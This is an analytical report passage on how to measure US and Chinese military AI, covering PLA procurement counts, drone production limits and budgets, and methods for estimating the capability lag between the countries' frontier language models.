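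The PLA requested AI for every domain of warfare. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to find American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, or make and detect deepfakes. Many were for decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests a course of action to a commander. Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had to be finished within three to six months. The researchers take this as a sign that the PLA is trying many ideas and expects some to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

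The figure of 9,000 counts procurement documents, not systems. The documents include statements of an intention to buy as well as open tenders, so a single purchase could appear more than once. CSET's definition includes any purchase that *may* involve developing or deploying AI, hardware that may enable it, and the collection or labelling of data. It excludes medical systems, though a broad definition of military AI might well include a military hospital's diagnostic software.

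A different filter gives a very different number. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by a company that sells data on Chinese procurement, found 1,617 AI tenders among more than 850,000 PLA records since 2020. It searched for two Chinese words meaning roughly "smart" and "intelligent". CSET found over five times as many documents in a much shorter period:

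CSET: 9,000 requests / 2 years = 4,500 a year
Datenna: 1,617 tenders / about 5.6 years ≈ 290 a year

The fifteenfold difference comes from the search methods and the underlying records, and says nothing about how much AI the PLA has.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers the next stage, with 2,857 notices of contracts awarded in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, an average of fewer than two notices each, which is consistent with many small trials. Dividing the awards by the requests gives about a third, but this is not the share of requests that become contracts, because the two sets do not track the same projects. Some requests appear twice, some awards answer requests from before 2023, and the PLA does not have to publish every award.

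The authors acknowledge other limits. The study covers no classified documents. It does not break the requests down by military task, because many are too vague or cover several tasks. The authors cannot tell whether any project produced something that worked or that a unit adopted. The original notices are no longer online and the authors withhold references to them, so other researchers cannot easily check the classification.

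In April 2026 two members of the team, McFaul and Bresnick, published a follow-up, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. This is the paper the Commission cites, and it describes requests for systems built on Chinese language models. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent penetration". Another request was for DeepSeek software to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export rules bar it from buying. According to the paper, hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 sought advanced American-designed AI hardware.

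These documents support the Commission's claim that the PLA is *seeking* American chips, but they do not support everything that McFaul and Bresnick conclude. McFaul and Bresnick write at one point that the PLA "is deploying those models", but their evidence consists of requests, which come at an earlier stage than deployment. They concede elsewhere that they cannot make comprehensive claims about adoption.

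Coverage of the November report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee also treats requests as use. ChinaTechNews's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a rewritten agency story, opens by saying that the PLA is actively using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber exercises. Its evidence is procurement records for servers that could run the models. It also mentions visits to the developer Zhipu by people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit, but nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The PLA may well be using these models, since they are free to download and its units have been asking for them for more than a year, but an analyst should enter them as "requested" until a unit is seen working with them.

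### Allowing for what is hidden

The simplest correction is to give a range. The lower figure includes only systems with direct evidence that units hold them. The higher figure adds systems that have probably reached units, though nobody has seen them there. A wide range shows that the count is uncertain, which a single figure in the middle would conceal.

Where two independent sources exist, the analyst can borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that award notices reveal 40 types of PLA recognition system and exercise footage reveals 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The first list has caught 12 of the 30 systems in the second, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all systems, then:

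Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 types
Types seen on at least one list = 40 + 30 − 12 = 58
Estimated unseen types = 100 − 58 = 42

This works only if appearing on one list makes a system neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. If the PLA tends to advertise and film the same systems, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If the notices mostly concern software and the footage mostly shows drones, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. The method also cannot find systems too secret to appear on either list, and the House committees' report has a classified annex and the Pentagon's has a classified version. The result is therefore a rough check on the range, and the method is best applied to one kind of system at a time.

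Secrecy also differs by stage. An army can hide a contract more easily than a drone that a thousand conscripts have learned to fly. Adjusting the count at every stage by the same percentage to allow for secrecy would probably overstate the number of hidden drones and understate the amount of hidden cyber software.

### Why software defeats the count

Software can be copied almost for free, so the number of copies means little. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System counts as one system if the analyst counts types. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said it had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. By February 2026 the Pentagon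 reported 1.1 million unique users out of a workforce of about three million. Both figures had been rising fast and are now out of date.

Maven and GenAI.mil count as two systems or as more than a million users, and neither number is a good measure. User counts give equal weight to an officer who plans strikes on Maven all day and a clerk who once asked GenAI.mil to shorten an email. Many people use both programs, so adding their user totals would count those people twice. "Unique" users is also a looser category than "active" users because it can include people who tried the software and never came back.

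More users do not necessarily mean more capability. In the test described earlier, 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of 2,000. An army that used the software to shrink its headquarters would have fewer users but find as many targets as before.

The PLA publishes no comparable figures, but some of its requests describe software that sounds similar to the American systems. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, which would combine parts of GenAI.mil and Maven. ChinaTechNews reports that the PLA has explored running DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks, for writing software and for AI agents. None of this gives a number of users, so China's entry should be "unknown". Entering zero would show an American lead that came from the United States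 publishing more data.

A better measure of headquarters software is the number of command posts at a stated level, such as brigade or division, whose staff rely on it in exercises. This counts a shared tool once for each headquarters that has adopted it. Outsiders can sometimes observe this reliance in American exercises, but very rarely in Chinese ones.

### One force, three counts

The choice of definition can matter more than any error in the data. Take two invented armed forces, whose equipment has all been issued to trained units:

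| Equipment | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that use machine learning to select and engage targets without a person | 300 | 100 |
| Drones with learned guidance or recognition, after a person picks the target | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Headquarters and office AI programs | 5 | 40 |
| People who use those programs | 600,000 | 30,000 |

A narrow definition counts only the weapons in the first row. A middle definition adds drones that use machine learning for guidance or recognition, and a broad definition adds every other AI tool. The total under the broad definition depends on whether programs or users are counted.

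| Definition | Force A | Force B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 300 | 100 | A, by 3 to 1 |
| Middle | 4,300 | 20,100 | B, by almost 5 to 1 |
| Broad, counting programs | 4,305 | 20,140 | B, by almost 5 to 1 |
| Broad, counting users | 604,300 | 50,100 | A, by 12 to 1 |

The lead switches between the two forces twice, although neither has gained or lost any items. The last row is also almost meaningless because it adds a number of drones to a number of people, but headline totals of "AI systems" often mix equipment and software in this way.

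The narrow count also depends on how soldiers use a weapon. The same drone may wait for a person's approval or attack by itself, depending on a setting. If a commander changed the rules, Force B could have 20,100 weapons in the narrow category overnight, and an outsider who inspected every drone would see no change in the hardware. The middle definition is therefore the most useful one for comparing weapons, because whether a drone contains recognition software is fairly stable and an engineer can check it on a captured or exported example. The analyst should list headquarters software separately, and give the narrow figure only when the question is about weapons that act without human approval.

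Nobody outside the PLA can fill in this table for China. An analyst can therefore also distort a comparison of the two countries by using a broad definition for the United States, where user numbers are public, and whatever definition the evidence allows for China.

### What a count leaves out

The best argument for counting is that it covers systems that exist and work. A system that units are using has got past the prototype stage, where Estes says most Pentagon AI programmes get stuck. Model scores and chip totals don't measure whether a country's military systems get that far. A list of systems is also easy to correct, because a critic can show that a particular entry was only a prototype.

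Critics reply that a count ignores quality, training and doctrine, meaning an army's settled ideas about how to fight. According to SANA, the Commission reports that Chinese researchers see a shortage of varied real-world data as an obstacle to better recognition in uncrewed systems. The Commission adds that lessons from Russian drones in Ukraine could help fill the gap. A Chinese drone that mistakes decoys for tanks would add as much to the count as an American one that does not, and the American drone could just as easily be the one that makes the mistake.

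*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, examines the PLA's training and whether it is ready for battle. The title is a Chinese expression for the softness of an army that has not fought for decades. The study draws on first-hand accounts from military operators in the United States, Japan, India, Taiwan and elsewhere who had met Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. These accounts can show whether crews react well to unexpected events, which no inventory records. They are biased, however, because the witnesses come mostly from rival armed forces and have seen the PLA only in peacetime.

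Doctrine affects which systems matter. The PLA aims to paralyse an opponent by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that its forces use to coordinate, so a few good tools for finding American ships could matter more than thousands of recognition drones in an army brigade. The CSET team did find a concentration of requests for maritime surveillance.

The definition of "in service" meets part of this objection by requiring trained operators, and an analyst can record exercise results beside each entry. But an army's reasons for wanting the systems also matter. The CSET researchers think the PLA values decision-support software partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement. If they are right, a growing number of Chinese decision tools would be a sign of weak command as well as technical progress, and the analyst should be slow to treat it as proof of a stronger force.

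## Estimating drone production capacity

A count of systems in service describes a force on one day. That is usually enough for ships or headquarters software, whose numbers change little from month to month. But with one-way attack drones, almost every flight uses one up, so after the first weeks of a war each side fights mostly with drones its factories have just delivered.

President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made about 4,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones, the most common kind of one-way attack drone, a day during 2024. The Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 drones in the first phase of its main drone programme, which would last an army seven and a half days if it used 4,000 a day.

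How much output matters depends on the length of the war. Suppose country A starts with 1,000,000 drones and builds 20,000 a month, while country B starts with 200,000 and builds 150,000 a month (both invented):

Drones available to A over t months: 1,000,000 + 20,000t
Drones available to B over t months: 200,000 + 150,000t
Equal when t = 800,000 / 130,000 ≈ 6.2 months

Country A has five times as many drones in stock as country B, and it has more to use in a war that ends by the summer. In a war that lasts a year, B has more to use, which a count of stocks does not show.

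### The scarcest input sets the output

A factory with 1,000 airframes and 400 motors can finish 100 four-rotor drones. The rule for a whole country is the same:

Sustainable output per month = the smallest value, over all inputs, of (monthly supply of the input ÷ amount needed per drone)

The inputs are airframes, motors and the magnets inside them, batteries, flight electronics, cameras, warheads and trained operators. Operators limit how many drones an army can fly rather than how many it can build, so the analyst should enter them as the number of flights that trained crews can make in a month. Here is an invented country:

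| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per drone | Drones it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 120,000 | 1 | 120,000 |
| Motors with magnets | 280,000 | 4 | 70,000 |
| Batteries | 90,000 | 1 | 90,000 |
| Sets of flight electronics | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Cameras | 110,000 | 1 | 110,000 |
| Warheads | 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 |
| Flights by trained operators | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |

This country can build 60,000 armed drones a month and fly 50,000 of them. Even if a report that its airframe factories had doubled their output were accurate, the country could still fly only 50,000 a month. Money can also limit production, if the government can't afford all the drones its factories could make.

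The analyst then compares output with use. Suppose the same country trains enough operators to fly 120,000 drones a month, which is about Putin's rate, so that warheads become its scarcest input. If it starts with 300,000 armed drones and builds 60,000 a month:

Months until the stock runs out = 300,000 / (120,000 − 60,000) = 5

After that it can fly only the 60,000 a month that it builds. The rate of use is the weak point of this step because armies tend to fly whatever they receive. Wartime use therefore partly reflects output and can't serve as an independent estimate of need. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

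### What Ukraine, Russia, China and the United States report

Ukraine publishes the most figures on drone production. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). A month earlier, he had given 10 million as a forecast for 2026 and said that industry could already double it (Костенко, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*, 2026). He has therefore used 10 million as both a forecast and a current rate, and 20 million as both a capacity and a goal.

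Other Ukrainian claims are inconsistent with these. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) adds that Ukraine makes even more bomber and interceptor drones than FPV drones, which would put the total above 16 million. One manufacturer, Grim Tech, claims to deliver up to 350,000 drones a month, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. That would be 4.2 million a year, or two-fifths of Zelensky's national total. The figure is more likely to be the company's capacity than its actual deliveries.

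Ukraine's defence ministry gives a better kind of figure, though only as a ratio. In October it said that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) misreports this in its headline. The ministry's figure covers deliveries to one buyer, not all production, since brigades and charities also buy drones directly, and the rise was almost 270%, not 370%. Since orders grew faster than deliveries, the backlog has probably grown too.

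In the autumn Zelensky said that Ukraine could build many times more drones than it could pay for, according to UA.News' *Ukraina jest w stanie produkować więcej dronów*. If so, money is Ukraine's scarcest input, and its output depends on European aid as much as on its factories. But he was also inviting other countries to finance joint production, which gave him a reason to emphasize spare capacity.

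Russia's figures are older. Putin put the country's 2024 total at more than 1.5 million drones of all types, and Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia planned to make about 2 million FPV drones that year. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, writes that Ukraine and Russia now each build "many millions" a year. This suggests that Russian output has grown, but the figure is too vague to show by how much.

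| Country | Figure | Who states it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10 million drones a year | Zelensky, July 2026 | Claimed production, all types |
| Ukraine | 3.7 times the 2025 level | Defence ministry, October 2026 | Deliveries to its procurement agency |
| Russia | More than 1.5 million in 2024 | Putin, April 2025 | Claimed production, all types |
| Russia | About 2 million FPV drones in 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence, 2025 | An enemy's estimate of a plan |
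| China | Close to 1 million by 2026 | Press reports, 2024–25 | One unconfirmed order |
| United States | 22,320 ordered, 13,440 delivered | Pentagon website, August 2026 | One programme, first phase |

This table is a poor basis for ranking the countries because it mixes a president's claim with a website's count of drones delivered. It does support the rougher conclusion that Ukraine and Russia make far more small attack drones than the United States. At the rate Zelensky claimed, Ukrainian factories produce 13,440 drones in about half a day.

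### China's position in drones and parts

China probably has the largest capacity of the four. DJI, based in Shenzhen, sells most of the world's civilian drones, and market analysts usually put its share at 70% or more. China's dominance in parts matters even more. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that China made more than 90% of the strongest type of permanent magnet, which is used in drone motors. A typical FPV motor contains 14 small magnets, so a four-rotor drone needs 56.

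Roblin says that Ukraine and Russia both reach their volumes by buying cheap Chinese components. Beijing could therefore reduce either side's output. In October 2024, Chinese sanctions cut off the battery supply of Skydio, the best-known American drone maker, and it had to ration customers to one battery per drone. To estimate what Ukraine could make without Chinese parts, an analyst should rerun the formula with only the motors, magnets and batteries that come from elsewhere.

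Much less is known about how many small attack drones China's military has bought. The main evidence is a reported order to Poly Technologies, and the reports do not show whether the company has delivered any. CSET's study of Chinese military procurement would probably have missed a bulk purchase, because the researchers selected notices using AI keywords and most of these drones have a human pilot.

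China's scarcest input for military drones is probably warheads, trained operators or the PLA's own willingness to buy, because its civilian industry could supply airframes, motors, batteries and cameras in very large numbers. Outsiders have little information about any of these three possible limits. Chinese civilian output is therefore an upper limit on military output, which could be far lower.

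### The Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is the best case for checking a production plan against results because the Pentagon publishes a running tally of its orders and deliveries. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes the original plan to buy about 340,000 one-way attack drones for $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon buys the drones in four rounds called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly and score the competing drones and the best companies receive orders. The plan called for twelve companies to make 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first round, and for five companies to make 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last.

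Officials have since given a lower target. West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, their prepared testimony to the Senate, spoke of more than 200,000 drones by January 2028 for $1.1 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD placing first Drone Dominance orders this week*, covering the Senate hearing, still gave the goal as more than 300,000. The two targets imply very different prices:

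Original plan: $1.0 billion / 340,000 ≈ $2,900 per drone
Revised target: $1.1 billion / 200,000 = $5,500 per drone

The revised average is higher than the price planned for the first round, even though the price is supposed to fall. Either 200,000 is a cautious minimum or much of the money pays for other things. The price goal for the end of the programme has also changed, from $2,300 in the original plan to less than $2,000 at the hearing and about $3,000 in June, as Edwards reports in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (2026). The Pentagon estimates that Ukraine pays between $500 and $1,500 per drone.

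The first round of orders fell short of the planned 30,000 drones. In June 2026 the programme's website listed 20,000 on order from 10 companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones*. Edwards reports that Travis Metz, who manages the programme, said that month, "We have ordered 30,000". The website is better evidence because it breaks the orders down by company, and Metz's number is the same as the planned one.

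Roblin found that the companies had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones by 25 August. The Pentagon had wanted half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half, but after more than five months only three of the 11 companies had finished. Some deliveries may not count yet, because the website marked every drone from three companies, including the first-round winner, Skycutter, as awaiting inspection.

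Companies had shipped only 2,960 drones when Breaking Defense checked in June, so they delivered roughly 4,000 a month over the summer. Because companies have achieved this rate, it is more useful than any of the targets, but it covers only one programme. The tally excludes, for example, the many attack drones that Perennial Autonomy has delivered directly to American units.

Roblin blames the delays on a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using key Chinese components, and companies struggled to find enough sensors, motors, batteries and electronics made elsewhere. The shortage may get worse, because West and Metz expected to exclude all motors and batteries from countries such as China from the second round onwards. If the 60,000 drones planned for that round all have four rotors, they will need 240,000 motors from other sources. The Pentagon knew about the shortage and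 hoped that large orders would persuade companies to build the missing factories. If they do, capacity in 2028 could be much higher than the slow deliveries of 2026 suggest.

The second round took place in August at Fort Carson in Colorado. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 19 companies flew 23 kinds of drone, and all 11 kinds tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. Only 24% had reached 10 kilometres in the first round, so drones from the two rounds are hardly the same product. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* also describes a small test of production, in which each company had about five weeks to deliver 120 armed drones and judges considered how well its manufacturing and supply chain performed.

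The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros Technologies and 8,000 from Perennial, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). An extra round on 13 November tested reusable bomber drones, and six of the eight companies taking part were Ukrainian, as Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports. Two main rounds remain in 2027. If the Pentagon buys all 60,000 drones from the second round:

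Still to order for a total of 200,000: 200,000 − 22,320 − 60,000 ≈ 118,000
Still to order for a total of 300,000: 300,000 − 22,320 − 60,000 ≈ 218,000

The lower target looks possible on paper, since the plan for the last round alone was 150,000 drones. But delivering them all by January 2028 would require several times the monthly rate of summer 2026.

### The $54.6 billion request

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which some reports call the Defense Autonomous Working Group, replaced the Pentagon's Replicator program and works on larger, long-range drones. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received for 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

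A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that nearly all of that sum, $53.6 billion, covers "all unmanned efforts", including operations, training and maintenance as well as purchases. Dividing the whole sum by $5,000 per drone, which gives 11 million drones, would therefore produce a bad estimate.

Congress has not agreed to it either. The Pentagon put the $53.6 billion into a separate bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", and its regular spending bill would give the group $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate committee's bill would provide an additional $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Both sums are many times the group's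 2026 budget but a few per cent of the request.

Senate appropriators preferred regular funding because the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. They also argue that one-off payments give companies little reason to build factories. By the end of November the reconciliation bill was close to failing, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, and the government was running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December. An analyst should therefore record the $54.6 billion as a request and leave it out of any estimate of output in 2027.

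### Drones with and without autonomy

None of these production figures measures AI, since they include drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target. Target recognition software can make a drone more autonomous. So can terminal guidance, which keeps the drone flying towards a target that a person has already chosen, even if jamming cuts the video link. Neros says its Archer AI drone has terminal guidance, Military Times reports, but this doesn't mean the drone can find a tank by itself.

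Edwards describes the Drone Dominance target as 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones, but West and Metz promised only one-way attack drones and expected that harder tests would push companies to add features that reduce the operator's workload. For the second round, company statements allow a rough ceiling. If all the drones ordered from Neros are the Archer AI, and all those from Perennial have the "autonomous engagement" it advertises, 22,000 of the planned 60,000 would have some autonomy from these two companies:

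22,000 / 60,000 ≈ 37%

Other winners may add to this. None of these statements shows how many drones will have target recognition.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, around 0.5% of its drone purchases that year. In 2025 the Pentagon paid Auterion for 33,000 guidance kits to send to Ukraine, a large increase but still small compared with an output of millions of drones. Neither Russia nor China publishes a comparable share.

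Chips are not the main obstacle. A drone can run recognition software on a small module such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, which Nvidia rates at 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 1% of its figure for an H100. A million drones with one module each would need:

1,000,000 × 1% = 10,000 H100e

This is less than 0.1% of Stanford's estimate of the world's AI compute, so a country's share of data-centre chips is almost no guide to how many smart drones it could build. Sanctions on the small modules are also hard to enforce. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that it had found a Jetson module in a Russian V2U drone. Cost is a bigger problem. At the end of 2024, Nvidia was selling a developer kit with this module for $249, half the price of the cheapest Ukrainian FPV drones. Guidance can run on simpler and cheaper chips, which is probably why it is spreading faster than recognition.

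A country can lead in producing airframes but trail in autonomy because they have different requirements. Airframes need magnets, batteries and assembly lines. Good recognition software needs varied footage of real targets, including camouflaged and damaged ones, and repeated tests against jamming. China has the factories, but Chinese researchers complain of a shortage of such data, according to the U.S.-China Commission. Ukraine has plenty of footage but buys many of its parts from China. Britain has signed a deal with Kyiv for battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms, the Kyiv Independent reports.

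The gap could close quickly, however, because an army whose drones already have a suitable camera and processor could add recognition to all of them in one update. It therefore helps to record the share of drones with suitable hardware separately from the share that uses it.

Autonomy can also make up for numbers. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Taking the middle of each range:

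100,000 piloted drones × 15% = 15,000 hits
20,000 guided drones × 75% = 15,000 hits

On these figures, a fivefold lead in output would give no advantage over an opponent whose drones all had working guidance. The hit rates probably overstate the benefit of autonomy, because they come from a field where developers need investors and buyers, and because an enemy will adapt with smoke, decoys and nets. But even half the improvement would matter more than most differences between official production claims.

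### Where the indicator works, and where it doesn't

Monthly drone output is a good indicator for a long land war between armies at short range. West and Metz told the Senate that small one-way attack drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine. Firsov says that Russian assault groups once numbered dozens of soldiers but now often consist of a few. Monthly output would also matter in a land war in Korea or the Baltic states, or in Taiwan if Chinese troops got ashore.

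Small-drone output is a weak guide to whether an invasion force would get ashore in Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and the Pentagon required its latest small drones to reach only 15. They also carry only a few kilograms of explosive, compared with more than 200 in the warhead of a Harpoon anti-ship missile. A navy crossing the strait has more to fear from missiles, submarines, mines and aircraft, and a million FPV drones in Chinese warehouses would do little to sink American ships. Some of the drones that could matter at sea are barely past the announcement stage and should not be counted as output. Vector, another company that won orders in the second round, has announced a jet-powered drone with a range of more than 600 miles and a payload of 110 pounds, according to Defense Daily.

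Admiral Samuel Paparo, who took over US Indo-Pacific Command in 2024, said that year that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. That would take long-range aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles, which need different factories and parts from FPV drones, so an analyst should estimate their output separately. The Pentagon said in November that it had sent more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, during 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that about 1,300 of them were one-way attack drones and more than 24,000 were defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to extend deliveries to the Indo-Pacific.

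There is also less reason to measure output if the campaign lasts only a month. If China blockaded Taiwan, drones from factories in California or Ukraine might never arrive, and Taiwan's own industry is small. DSET, a Taiwanese think tank, estimated that it produced no more than 10,000 drones in 2024. For the first weeks of that war, it would be more useful to count the drones already on the island, with warheads fitted and operators trained to fly them.

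## Measuring the gap between the best models

Unlike drone output, the lag between the two countries' best models helps indicate which country will first have AI that can do AI research or break into networks at scale. Analysts cannot observe this lag directly, so they estimate it from test scores and release dates by finding when the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best.

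### From scores to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 points. To measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available on each day and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better. The lag is the time between those two days. Epoch counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point.

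Here is the calculation for 20 April 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, using the scores that Epoch AI published that spring:

Best Chinese model on 20 April 2026: Kimi K2.6, 151.6 points
Best American models until 17 November 2025: GPT-5 and its close relatives, about 150 points
Best American model from 18 November 2025: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 points
Lag: 18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days ≈ 5 months

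Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4 points. The American lead grew from 6.1 to 7.8 points, but the lag was still five months, because the date when an American model first passed 151.6 had not changed. The lag shows how long ago the leader reached the follower's level, but not how far the leader has advanced since.

Small differences in score can also change the lag a great deal. For the two weeks before Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model was GLM-5.1, from the Beijing company Z.ai, with 149.94 points. GPT-5, released in August, had scored 150.00. Epoch's one-point rule treats the two as equal, so the lag runs from November and was 4.6 months on the day GLM-5.1 came out. Without the rule, the 0.06-point difference would move the start back to August and make the lag eight months, even though Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1. The lag on a single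 day can easily be wrong by a few months, so an average over many days is safer.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. But Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, so the American frontier hardly moved for most of those 14 months. The longest lag in months was therefore not necessarily the largest gap in capability.

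Epoch's 2026 figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. From January to late May, the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind. Epoch used a more lenient rule for this comparison. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's main score to be higher, the average would have been six months. In November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimated gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the longer-run average for China.

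### How CAISI puts models and questions on one scale

CAISI uses item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to compare people who sit exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI records which tasks each model solved and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record. Because the method also estimates difficulty, it can compare models evaluated on different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap. Epoch's index uses a similar method, but it treats each benchmark as a single item and also estimates how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

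CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800:

Odds ratio = 10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. To estimate the lag, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and fits a line through each country's frontier models. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

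The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI gave each field the same weight, and each benchmark the same weight within its field.

| Benchmark | Share of the score | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 20% | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 20% | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 10% | 78% | 44% |
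| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in public code) | 10% | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 10% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 10% | 96% | 90% |
| Three school mathematics competitions | 20% | 96–100% | 96–97% |

V4 Pro trails by more than 30 percentage points on the first three benchmarks and by seven points or less on the others. Those three make up half of the score, so the eight-month estimate depends heavily on CAISI's decision to include them and the weight it gives them.

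The main dispute is whether that makes the estimate unfair. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put its model about two months behind. CAISI replies that it committed to its list before seeing any results. Otherwise, a government with a stake in the answer could have picked the tests that its rival failed. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles. The weight given to each subject is also a choice. An analyst who cared mainly about scientific uses could reasonably halve the weight on hacking, which would probably shrink the lag.

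CAISI's next estimate of the gap was lower, at six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro's 44%.

The drop from eight months to six is not clear evidence that China is catching up, because some of it may come from a change in the benchmarks. The July assessment lists benchmarks in only four fields and leaves out abstract reasoning, one of the areas where V4 Pro did worst.

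### Measuring the lag in hacking

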